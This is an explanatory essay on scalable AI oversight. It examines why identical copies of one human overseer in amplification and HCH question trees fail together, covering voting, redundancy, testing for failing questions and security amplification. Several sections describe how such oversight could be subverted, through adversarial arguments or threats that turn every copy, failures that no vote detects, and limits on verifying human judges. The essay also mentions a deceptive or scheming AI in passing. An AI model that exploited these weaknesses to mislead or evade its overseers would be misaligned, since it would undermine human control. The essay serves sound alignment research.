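# Correlated failures among identical copies of one human overseer

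## Question-answering trees built from copies of one person

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI use a large tree of questions, in which copies of one person, the overseer, answer every question. The question at the top is too hard for anyone to answer alone, so the copy there splits it into easier subquestions and hands these to other copies, who may split them again. The copies pass their answers back up the tree until the one at the top can answer the original question. Each copy is an instance of the overseer, started afresh to answer one question, and each place in the tree where this happens is called a node.

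Relying on copies of one carefully chosen person is attractive because, if that person is sensible and honest, the copies should be too. But a question that reliably misleads the overseer also misleads every copy who receives it, so asking more copies only repeats the bad answer. How serious this is depends on how such trees work, how large they get and why copies fail.

### Iterated amplification

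Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known method of this kind, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Training a model requires some signal of how well it is doing, and they wanted a way to train models on tasks where that signal is hard to get. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably pick the better of two designs for a city's transit system just by looking at them, and waiting to see how each turns out takes about a decade per example.

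Christiano and colleagues build the missing signal out of easier judgements. A person, H, receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. The current model, X, answers the subquestion. H asks another, and after several rounds H composes an answer to the original question. The paper writes Amplify^H(X) for this combination of one person and several copies of the model. X then trains on the questions and answers that the combination has produced, so that it learns to produce in one step what took H many. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, calls this training step "distillation". The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

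At first X answers at random, so H handles the simple questions alone and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can do that, H can break slightly harder questions into simple ones, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H". For example, if each person has two helpers, and the first helpers are useless, then after n rounds of training the model stands in for a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is more than a million by the twentieth round. The model learns to give the answers such a tree would give, without anyone ever running the whole tree.

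The experiments in the 2018 paper covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example splits, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. This is decent evidence that the training cycle can remain stable, but as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, it doesn't show that people can split real questions well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among techniques that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

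### HCH

Christiano had described the ideal version of the tree in January 2016. In his description, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without limit. Christiano called this recursive process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as the most precise account he then had of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, and added that it had plenty of problems.

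The recursion in this definition ends if Hugh answers whatever he can and splits the rest into questions simpler than the one he received. If he passed every question on unchanged, the definition would be circular, and each copy would consult another forever without any of them doing any work.

Ought, a non-profit that studied whether people could solve hard problems this way, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose the copy at the top finds this too much to do at once and asks three other copies for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, one product each. The copy given 300 × 5019 asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, which that copy works out directly as 15,057. The copy above adds two zeros and sends up 1,505,700. The other two products come back as 250,950 and 5,019, and the copy at the top adds the three numbers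 to get 1,761,669. The copy that worked out 3 × 5019 did not know what the result was for, and the copy at the top did no multiplication. Ought describes HCH as the limiting case of this procedure, with no cap on the number of copies.

Arithmetic is the easy case because its answers can be checked. The transit question is closer to what the method is for. Christiano and colleagues divide their example, a comparison of two designs, into usefulness, total cost and possible risks. They then divide cost into construction, maintenance, effects that nobody pays for in money, and the trade-off between costs now and costs later. That trade-off depends partly on how much we care about the future for its own sake. No one can check the answer to that question by looking it up, so the tree uses whatever the overseer thinks.

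### What counts as a failure

A failure is an answer that is badly wrong or that the copy did not give in good faith. Most answers in a large tree will be imperfect, but that alone doesn't make them failures. A copy who estimates the upkeep of a tram line ten per cent too low has made an ordinary error, which the copy above can allow for. A copy who drops three zeros from the figure has failed, and so has one who has privately decided which design the city should choose and skews the estimate to favour it.

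Christiano was mostly concerned with good faith. He called the behaviour he wanted "corrigible", meaning honest, forthcoming with useful information, and willing to follow instructions. It makes sense to count gross blunders as well, because the copy who receives a bad figure often can't tell whether carelessness or malice produced it, and the damage may be the same.

A tree can also fail because of how it divides the work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks drew out what a conversation was about but left out whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, which was what mattered. It is fair to blame the node that split the task, since choosing subquestions is part of answering. Ought raises a harder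 possibility, in which no copy does anything that looks like a mistake given what they can see, but the result is still bad because nobody sees the whole, and making individual nodes more reliable wouldn't fix that.

Failures of single nodes are trouble enough, because there are so many nodes. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes for a question and 100 fast copies of oneself to delegate to, each of whom has 15 minutes and 100 copies too. The first level below the top holds 100 copies, the next 10,000 and the third a million, which makes 1,010,101 nodes in all. Let p be the average failure rate, meaning the share of the tree's questions on which a copy fails, with each question counted as often as it comes up. Even if p is one in a million, the expected number of failures in this tree is about one. If the failures are independent of each other, the chance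 of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^1,010,101 ≈ 64 per cent.

If p is one in a thousand, the expected number of failures in the tree is about a thousand. This number is the size of the tree multiplied by p, regardless of how the failures cluster. Clustering does affect the probability of having no failures, so the formula above is wrong when copies fail together.

One bad answer among a million sometimes doesn't matter, because the copy above notices something odd or the conclusion doesn't depend on it. But suppose the copy asked for 3 × 5019 had swapped two digits and replied 15,075. The final answer would have been 1,763,469, which is 1,800 too high but looks just as plausible as the right one. A bad answer at the top makes the final answer wrong, and one lower down can spread upwards if the copies who use it aren't careful. In the toy experiments of 2018, accuracy fell slightly with each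 extra level, because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers from the level below.

Long chains of steps have the same weakness. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out that a system with a 1 per cent error rate per step should go wrong after about 100 steps of a million-step task. But they got a language model through more than a million steps of a puzzle without an error by having several runs of the model vote on each step. Voting worked because the runs seldom made the same mistake on the same step.

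### Chance failures and attacks

Whether copies of a person would fail independently depends on why they fail. Christiano expected copies of himself to work together honestly almost all the time, but he thought one might occasionally misbehave by chance. He suggested that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. That figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and p is likewise best treated as an unknown. Other situations, which he called "attacks", might make him misbehave consistently. For example, a clever argument might persuade a copy of him to sabotage the whole collaboration.

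He wrote that ten copies of him would all misbehave if shown that argument. On an ordinary question, when one copy misbehaves on his one day in a million, the other nine still answer normally, and anyone who compares the ten answers can see that something is wrong. After an attack, the comparison may reveal nothing, because all ten copies found the same argument convincing and their agreement looks exactly like that of ten copies who are right.

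A slip is a chance failure that another copy given the same question would probably not repeat. A fixed failure is one that the question itself causes, so every copy repeats it. "Fixed failure" is a broader term than "attack" because it doesn't require an attacker. An enemy could supply an argument that makes every copy fail, but a copy could also stumble on it while researching something else, or receive it from a copy further down the tree that meant no harm. A question with a tempting wrong answer is also enough, if the overseer is the sort of person who would fall for it.

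Christiano proposed a separate remedy for each problem. Reliability amplification combines several copies who will probably behave well into a group that misbehaves less often than any one of them. This works because two copies are very unlikely to misbehave at the same time. Security amplification aims to make a group harder to attack than any of its members by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

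If two copies of the overseer start in the same state and read the same words, one can want to destroy the world while the other does not only if something else differs between them. The process that produces the answers might have some randomness in it, or the copies might come from different days in the overseer's life. If nothing differs, every failure will recur whenever a copy in that state reads the same words, including failures that would have been one-off lapses in the living person. The design of the tree can also cause lapses to repeat. Ought suggests saving each answer and reusing it whenever the same question comes up again, which could spare the copies an enormous amount of repeated work, but a saved mistake would then be reused at every node with that question.

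One advantage of fixed failures is that the questions that cause them (the overseer's failure set) are the same for every copy, so someone might find them before the tree runs.

### What the copies are in practice

No one can copy a person today. According to the Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), a working simulation of a small animal's brain may be several years off, and one of a human brain might come within the lifetime of people now living. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulations of organisms with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but that a human brain has about a million times more neurons than a fruit fly's.

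In HCH, the copies of an overseer are an idealisation, useful for working out what a tree would do if the imitation were perfect. In anything that someone could build now, they are runs of a trained model. Christiano allowed for this in 2016 with a variant of HCH in which an algorithm predicts what the person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. Iterated amplification also uses a trained model, X, in place of the helpers from the start. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines the answers, so that H is needed only some of the time.

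The two meanings of "copy" imply different failures. An ideal copy fails where the overseer would fail, while a model can reproduce the overseer's mistakes and also make its own, on questions the real person would have answered easily. Someone who finds a bad answer in such a tree can tell which kind of mistake it is by asking the overseer the same question, provided that the overseer is still available and a person can answer the question unaided.

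## Why identical copies fail together

Two copies of the overseer can be identical in three senses, and how often they fail on the same questions depends on which sense applies.

In the loosest sense, identical copies are copies of the same person. One might come from a Monday morning in the overseer's life and another from a Friday evening after a bad week. They share a character and nearly all of their beliefs, but they differ in mood, tiredness and what they were last thinking about. "The same" is similarly ambiguous in neuroscience, where "the same" neuron can respond differently to a repeated stimulus. *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015) points out that such a neuron is the same only anatomically. Its state has changed, because an organism that thinks and acts is never in exactly the same state twice. In the visual and auditory cortex, activity in the surrounding network explains much of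 the variation in a single neuron's responses.

Copies could instead start from one snapshot of the overseer, with the same last memory and the same amount of caffeine in their blood. If two such copies read the same question, only chance events while they think can make their answers differ. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (2014) lists three sources of variability in the nervous system: unobserved changes of state, chaotic network dynamics, and physical noise. A shared snapshot removes the first. It also stops chaos from causing differences by itself, since a chaotic network without noise always behaves the same way from the same starting state. Physical noise remains, because heat makes the ion channels in neurons open and close at random, and a chaotic network could amplify a few such differences.

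Nobody knows how often neural noise would lead identical copies to different answers, but *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (2013) gives some reason to think it would happen rarely. An isolated neuron responds almost identically each time it receives the same fluctuating current, often to within a millisecond, despite the noise in its ion channels. The connections between neurons are less reliable, but their errors are largely independent, so they tend to average out in a neuron that takes input from many of them. However, these findings come from single cells and sensory cortex, and noise has much longer to build up when a person spends 15 minutes on an argument.

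Copies are identical in the strictest sense if they also get the same random noise during the run. Nothing can vary between these exact copies, so their answers match word for word. Living brains can't share noise this way, but software can, because a program usually gets its noise from a random number generator and two runs can use the same numbers. Reusing saved answers, as Ought suggested, also makes the answers match, whatever the copies are like.

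"The same question" must include everything a copy reads, including instructions and replies from other copies. Exact copies who receive the same question at two nodes will send out the same subquestions and get the same replies. With same-state copies, one helper's mistake could leave the copies at the two nodes working from different material.

### The failure set

The simplest model of an overseer is a function f: X → Y from questions to answers. Given a question x, the overseer and every exact copy always answer f(x).

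UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a looser model in its work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. It writes the human as H: X → ΔY, where ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Asking H the same question twice draws twice from one distribution, so the answers can differ. This model fits copies in the same state, and it also fits copies from different days if the distribution is wide enough to cover the overseer's moods. UK AISI notes that a procedure can correct for noise in H by sampling enough, but has to ask different questions where H is systematically wrong.

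With a distribution, each question has its own chance of failure, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With a function the chance is always 0 or 1, so the overseer's failure set has a sharp boundary:

F = {x : f(x) is a failure}.

If μ is the question distribution, p is the probability that a question drawn from μ falls in F.

The choice of μ can change p enormously. UK AISI considers assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and then asks which questions the fraction refers to. They could be the questions people normally receive or the ones that trained debaters end up asking them, and the two sets might have little in common. The same problem arises with a tree. Suppose F makes up a millionth of the questions people normally ask the overseer, but the tree's questions come from an unusual area of philosophy where F makes up a tenth. Then p is 0.1 for this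 tree, although the overseer hasn't changed. Someone running the tree can at least record its questions, whereas the distribution of questions people normally receive may be harder to determine.

### Voting

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by building three of each and taking a vote. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed this method for computers in spacecraft and military systems, where nobody could make repairs. Three identical modules do the same work, and a voting circuit passes on the output that at least two of them produce.

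Suppose three overseers answer the same question, and each fails with probability p independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The vote fails about three times in 10,000 if p is one in a hundred, and about three times in a trillion if p is one in a million. Lyons and Vanderkulk noted that the method does not help when modules fail half the time and helps most when they are already reliable.

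If the three overseers are instead exact copies of one, they all answer well when the question lies outside F, and they all fail, with a unanimous vote, when it lies inside. The vote therefore fails with probability p, the same as a single copy, and a thousand copies would do no better. At p = 10⁻⁶, a vote among three exact copies is more than 300,000 times as likely to fail as a vote among three independent overseers.

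The formula for independent overseers is a slight simplification. Each module in the 1962 analysis outputs a 0 or a 1, so there is always a majority and two failed modules always agree. People who fail on an open question might give different bad answers, leaving the vote without a winner but at least revealing a problem. Good answers can also differ in wording, so counting the votes requires a way to recognize equivalent answers. Exact copies avoid both complications because they all give the same answer, good or bad.

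Voting is most useful on small pieces of work. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with only a 37 per cent chance of completing its task. If engineers split it into 60 equally reliable modules, triplicate each module and vote after each one, the chance rises to 95 per cent, assuming the voting circuits never fail. The obvious equivalent in a tree is to vote at every node rather than once at the top. But the calculation also assumes that the modules fail independently. If the three copies of each module always failed together, the chance would still be 37 per cent, even with three times as many modules.

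The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996 because two identical units failed together. The units tracked the rocket's orientation and movement, with one active and the other on standby, and had the same hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both stopped almost simultaneously. Their software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, could not convert one of the values that the new rocket's flight produced. Each unit treated this as an error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The standby unit stopped first, so the rocket had no backup when the active one stopped.

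The Board attributed the decision to shut down to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A spare is a sensible precaution against those, but neither unit had a hardware fault, and a third unit of the same design would presumably have shut down too.

### Agreement

A person who hears the same answer from several copies might feel more confident in it, even without a formal vote. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined when this kind of confidence makes sense for a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust and notices that one has more supporters. In one of his examples, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the novice learns nothing more from counting them than from hearing the guru's opinion.

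Goldman proves this with a likelihood ratio. Let H be some claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another does. The strength of X as evidence for H is the probability of X if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. For both beliefs together, the ratio is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The last factor is what the second expert adds. If Y is certain to follow X whether or not H is true, that factor's numerator and denominator are both 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing.

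The proof requires only that once one copy believes H, the other is certain to believe it too, whether or not H is true. It therefore applies to exact copies, even though they aren't followers, since neither needs to know what the other thinks. Suppose the overseer gets 99 in 100 yes-or-no questions right, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the odds on H start out even. One copy's "yes" raises the odds to 99 to 1. A "yes" from a second exact copy leaves them there, whereas a "yes" from an independent overseer of the same accuracy would raise them to 9,801 to 1.

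Occasional disagreement doesn't necessarily make agreement informative. Goldman shows that a second expert, Y, adds nothing even if Y follows the first expert, X, only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. For agreement to count, Y must be less likely to agree with X when X is wrong. Same-state copies can meet this condition, because a slip is less likely to recur than a good answer. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against a slip, but not against a fixed failure.

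A second expert can also meet Goldman's condition by looking separately at the facts, or by examining the first expert's reasons and trying to rebut them. The result about exact copies doesn't settle whether a copy could help in the second way, because a copy who looks for the flaw in another copy's answer is answering a different question, which may or may not be in F.

An agreement check has the same weakness as a vote. The engineering counterpart of the check is dual redundancy, in which two modules do the same work and a comparator raises an error flag if their outputs differ (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*). The flag doesn't show which module is right, so something else has to resolve the disagreement, for example by resetting the system. In a tree, that could mean leaving the question unanswered.

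With two independent overseers, a bad answer passes the check only if both fail and give the same bad answer, so the probability is at most p². If only one fails, they disagree and refuse to answer, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is one in a hundred, at most one question in 10,000 gets a bad answer and about 2 per cent get none. Two exact copies never disagree, so they never refuse, and they accept a bad answer with probability p.

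Flad and colleagues also describe ways of keeping modules from failing together. Engineers can place them apart, so that one burst of radiation doesn't hit them all, or run the same computation several times. These precautions work against faults that occur at a particular place or moment, but not against fixed failures, which aren't tied to either.

### The effect on a whole tree

Shared failure also has one benefit. A vote or an agreement check is useful when copies fail separately, because good answers can then outvote or expose a bad one. But if any bad answer in a tree might ruin the conclusion, all the answers need to be good, which is more likely when failures happen together.

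A standard result in reliability theory, given by Huseby and Dahl in *STK3405*, a lecture from the University of Oslo, applies to parts that are "associated". This roughly means that when some parts work, the others are no less likely to work. (Formally, any two yes-or-no functions of the parts that never fall when a part improves have non-negative covariance.) The probability that all the parts work is then at least as high as it would be if they were independent, and the probability that at least one works is at most as high. Exact copies answering the same question are the extreme case. If each overseer fails to answer well with probability p, a hundred independent overseers all answer well with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, and at least one answers well with probability 1 − p¹⁰⁰. For a hundred exact copies, both probabilities are 1 − p.

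This matters to a tree only if questions repeat. Consider a tree with 10⁷ nodes, an average failure rate of p = 10⁻⁶, and only 10⁵ distinct questions, each appearing 100 times. Suppose the distinct questions are drawn independently from the question distribution, so whether one is in F doesn't affect whether another is.

If every failure is an independent slip, the chance that the tree contains at least one is

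1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent.

If every failure is fixed, the 100 nodes with a given question fail together or not at all. The tree is then free of failures as long as none of its 100,000 distinct questions is in F, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The expected number of failed nodes is 10 in both cases. With slips, most trees contain between five and fifteen. With fixed failures, about 90.5 per cent of trees contain none, about 9 per cent have one failing question and therefore 100 failed nodes, and about 0.5 per cent have two or more failing questions.

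| | Independent slips | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failed node | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Expected number of failed nodes | 10 | 10 |
| Average number of failed nodes in trees that have any | 10 | 105 |
| Chance that at least one node fails if every node takes a vote of three copies | 0.003% | 9.5% |

Fixed failures look much better than slips in the top row of the table and much worse in the bottom row. A vote of three copies at each node cuts the failure rate from slips to about 3 × 10⁻¹², so ten million nodes would have a 0.003 per cent chance of containing a failed vote. Voting triples the number of answers the tree needs, but it nearly eliminates failures from slips. It does not reduce fixed failures, so the 9.5 per cent figure is unchanged.

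Even without voting, whether a 9.5 per cent chance of 100 failures is better than near certainty of about 10 depends on how many bad answers the tree can tolerate. If one bad answer is enough to ruin the conclusion, the 9.5 per cent chance is clearly better. But a tree might still reach the right conclusion despite a few scattered slips, especially if somebody compares answers to the same question from different parts of the tree. This comparison would expose a slip, but not a failure that every copy repeats.

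The 9.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how often questions repeat. If all ten million questions were different, the chance of at least one fixed failure would be 99.995 per cent, the same as for slips, because each question would appear at only one node. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^D, where D is the number of distinct questions. Enlarging the tree does not raise it if the added nodes only repeat questions already in the tree.

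Real trees are unlikely to repeat every question equally often, since some basic questions might come up constantly and others only once. If a question's chance of being in F doesn't depend on how often it comes up, the expected number of failures is still 10 and the chance of at least one is still 9.5 per cent, but the worst case is much worse. For example, if half of all the nodes dealt with the same question, there would be a one-in-a-million chance of five million failures at once. The most common questions could plausibly also be simple ones that the overseer rarely gets wrong, which would make the tree safer than this example suggests.

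The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, because all the questions in a tree descend from one question at the top. A tree about a city's transit system will contain closely related questions, and an overseer who misunderstands, for example, how people value their time may fail on many of them. For a given p, this clustering makes a tree less likely to contain any failures but increases the number of failures in trees that have any.

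Several trees can share failures too. Suppose a thousand trees on different topics all use the same 10⁵ basic questions. With slips, nearly every tree would contain a few failures of its own. With fixed failures, there is about a 90.5 per cent chance that no tree contains any and a 9.5 per cent chance that all thousand contain the same ones. Comparing the trees with one another wouldn't reveal these shared failures.

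## Finding the failing questions in advance

A fixed failure survives any vote among copies, but for the same reason it will show up in a test, provided that somebody tests the right question. This suggests an argument for relying on copies of one person after all:

1. The overseer's failure set stays the same between the tests and the run of the tree.
2. Testers can find the questions in it.
3. Every copy fails on the same questions, so one search covers every node.
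4. Copies can refuse to answer the questions that the testers found.

If all of this is true, fixed failures can't spoil the tree's answer, although refusals may leave it without one. Because the copies are exact, one search covers every node, and the set of failing questions stays the same as long as nobody alters the overseer. If chance affects the answers, testing is harder, because one good answer doesn't show that a question is safe. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the failing questions and deciding what to do about them.

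### Questions that could turn an overseer

The most dangerous kind of failing question would change a researcher's goals so much that the researcher stopped answering in good faith. David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, called such questions "adversarial" and argued in 2022 that they probably exist.

Political tracts are one historical example, having persuaded many people to abandon their old goals and devote themselves to new ones. Udell doubted that these would be much of a problem for a tree, because its designers would choose a level-headed overseer and because it is hard to convert anyone with a tweet-length text. He worried more about threats. For example, a copy might run a theorem-proving program to check a model of the world and get back a valid proof that many simulated copies of him will be tortured unless he answers in a certain way. A sensible person who could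 find no error in the proof might well give in.

His most general argument concerns the number of possible questions. Even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 characters. Nearly all are nonsense, and most of the ideas in the rest have never occurred to anyone. Brains didn't evolve to withstand arbitrary text, so it would be remarkable if people had already met the most disruptive strings. This is a good reason to think that the failure set isn't empty, but it doesn't show how often a tree would run into a bad string, since the set would be non-empty even if only one string in 10⁴⁰⁰ were bad.

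Udell's main remedy is a rulebook for the overseer to follow, so nobody has to find the individual questions. The rulebook forbids certain risky methods, such as an open-ended search through possible computations. It might also require the reply "unable to safely answer this question" to anything about politics or decision theory. A copy who follows it doesn't have to judge whether a particular argument is dangerous, because whole subjects are off limits.

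The rulebook depends on guessing correctly which questions are dangerous, and it rules out a lot of useful work. A commenter on Udell's post objected that moral and social progress is unavoidably political, so the tree couldn't help with it. Udell accepted this, but hoped that a tree limited to safer subjects could help design a better AI system, which could take on politics later. Even comparing two transit systems might be too political, since the comparison depends partly on how much we care about future generations. The commenter also pointed out that a rival could confront people with a decision-theoretic problem whether or not they wanted to think about it, and Udell admitted he had no adequate answer.

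### Security amplification

Security amplification, Christiano's plan for splitting questions until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack, needs a measure of complexity. He imagined that someone asks him to name a question at random. He might type random characters, or ask about something in his own life. Half the time, he would pick a random question and then choose one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. Let r(Q) be the probability that he ends up naming Q. The complexity of Q is then

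k(Q) = −log r(Q).

A question he would name once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits (using base-2 logarithms), and one he would name once in 10³⁰ tries has about 100 bits. Length doesn't matter directly, so a short question can be complex if it is strange enough.

Subquestions tend to be simpler on this measure because many different questions lead to the same one. "When did [a] happen?" could come up in asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question leads to N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′, then

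r(Q′) > [r(Q₁) + r(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

If N is 16 and a hundred equally likely questions lead to Q′, then Q′ is more than three times as likely as any one of them, and therefore simpler. But if only one question leads to Q′, the formula allows Q′ to be up to 32 times less likely than that question. So with N at 16, a split is sure to help only if the subquestion omits about five bits of information about the original question. For example, a copy who gives a helper an entire long argument and asks what is wrong with it has not made the question simpler.

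Suppose questions below complexity k⁰ are too simple to split further, and the simplest attack on the overseer has complexity kᴬ. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, the copies can keep splitting a question until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. Repeating the process with groups of copies in place of single copies should then raise the complexity of the simplest attack each time.

Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one and hoped somebody would improve it. He also acknowledged that pieces of work that are safe individually can be unsafe when combined. For example, one copy might work out what the user wants, and another might work out which action is best according to those values. Neither copy has done anything alarming, but together they have chosen an action by optimising for what may be a poor description of the user's wishes.

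The plan also depends on the simple questions containing no attacks. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming this for 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰, but he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. These figures are intuitions, though 10⁸ questions is few enough that someone could search them for attacks.

### An overseer with few possible inputs

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, called the person in this plan a "low bandwidth overseer". A high-bandwidth overseer takes any request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to handle it. A low-bandwidth overseer reads only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Both the question and the replies from helpers must come from this set, and the overseer passes anything larger to other copies without looking at it.

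Very little fits into such an input. Saunders estimates that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or to greyscale images of 6 to 24 pixels.

At the lower end, a lookup table could replace the overseer. Someone could record what the overseer does with each of the 10⁸ inputs. At a thousand characters per entry, the table would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

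Filling in the table takes the most work. At 30 seconds per question, 10⁸ questions take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 400 working years. A government or a large company could afford to employ 400 people for a year. But 30 seconds is Christiano's allowance for generating a question, and a careful answer may take much longer. At 15 minutes each, the total is about 12,000 working years, not counting the time needed to judge the answers. For 10³⁰ questions, 30 seconds each would take about 4 × 10²⁴ working years.

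Christiano thought that testers who deliberately looked for trouble would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. At that rate, a search that would take 400 years at random would take between five months and 40 years. This only speeds up finding an attack. To show that no input in the table causes a failure, someone still has to check every input. They would need to work from a list, because 10⁸ random draws from 10⁸ equally likely questions would miss about 37 per cent of them.

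No living overseer could answer every question on the list. At 30 seconds per question, one person would get through about a tenth of it in a 40-year career, and would probably have changed considerably by the end. The answers would have to come from copies or from a model that imitates the overseer.

### What a clean record proves

If there are too many questions to test them all, testers have to rely on a sample. When each question is drawn at random and fails with probability p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. After n operations without one, for n above 30, surgeons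 can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

A clean record of 10⁸ tests therefore puts the limit at 3 in 10⁸. At that rate, a tree with 10¹⁰ distinct questions could still contain about 300 failing ones. The true number may well be zero, and the test results are consistent with either number.

Showing by random sampling that a whole tree is unlikely to contain a fixed failure takes many more tests than checking every distinct question in the tree. To keep the chance of any fixed failure among D distinct questions below 5 per cent, the failure rate p must be below about 0.05/D, and establishing this takes about 60 × D tests without a failure. For a tree with 10⁵ distinct questions, that is six million tests, or about 24 working years at 30 seconds each. Checking the 10⁵ questions themselves would take five months.

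Nobody knows in advance exactly which questions the copies in a tree will ask, but its operators could run it once, record the questions and check the answers before using the result. If the checkers replaced a bad answer, the copies above it might ask different subquestions, so the checkers would have to repeat the process until no new questions appeared. This would be slow, but it makes more sense than sampling when the same questions come up often in the tree.

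The 3/n rule also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the tree's questions. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) gives this as a condition for statistically valid testing of safety-critical software, along with a reliable way to tell whether the software responded correctly. Under these conditions, the paper considers it feasible to demonstrate failure rates down to about one in 10,000. At that rate, we would expect a thousand failures in a tree of ten million distinct questions.

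Testing one question at a time can also miss problems that arise between copies. Another commenter on Udell's post expected the worst trouble to come from self-repairing patterns, which copies pass on to each other and restore when disturbed. These patterns would look like exaggerated ordinary human habits, and each answer in them might seem reasonable on its own.

### Recognising a failure

To find a failing question, someone has to notice that the overseer's answer to it is bad. The overseer is unlikely to notice, because someone who finds an argument convincing will usually approve of an answer based on it. A different person has to judge the answers, and that person has to be right about the questions the overseer gets wrong.

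Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, raised a version of this problem with Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI. Irving had proposed a debate protocol that tolerates human errors on up to a fraction ε of questions. Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify a value of ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known correct answers.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. If developers also know the distribution of questions, which he said is hard, they can compare these answers with the ordinary ones to get some idea of ε. The second was that developers could raise ε until the protocol started to get in the way of useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", and it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

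Using expert teams is the better of these ideas, but it limits the number of tests. If ten experts spend a day on each question, a thousand questions take 40 working years, and finding no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Covering 10⁸ questions would take four million working years.

Experts may also disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that existing oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every subtask, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Breaking up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question how far that holds for alignment research. Debate also requires assumptions about the judges. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) works only for sufficiently stable problems,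 and the paper proves it optimal unless one assumes more about the structure of human judgements.

Testers have an easier job because they are looking only for failures, not for every answer that could be better. They can spot a cost estimate with three zeros missing even if they would disagree about the right figure. An estimate that someone has quietly skewed by 30 per cent is much harder to catch.

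Missed failures weaken the limit that clean tests put on the failure rate. If the judges catch only half of the failures, the limit after n clean tests doubles to 6/n. If they share the overseer's blind spot and catch none, even a billion clean tests put no limit on the rate. False alarms are a separate problem, because judges who wrongly object to one good answer in a thousand would raise about 100,000 of them in 10⁸ tests, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

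### Repairing the overseer

When testers find an argument that fools the overseer, they can warn the overseer about it. Christiano expected to do something like this, and thought that if a search turned up attacks, it would probably be possible to strengthen the overseer against them. But the warning changes the overseer whom the testers examined. It may prevent the failure they found and cause others, for instance by making the overseer so suspicious that they dismiss honest reports from their helpers. The warned overseer might fail on far fewer questions, but the earlier tests don't establish that.

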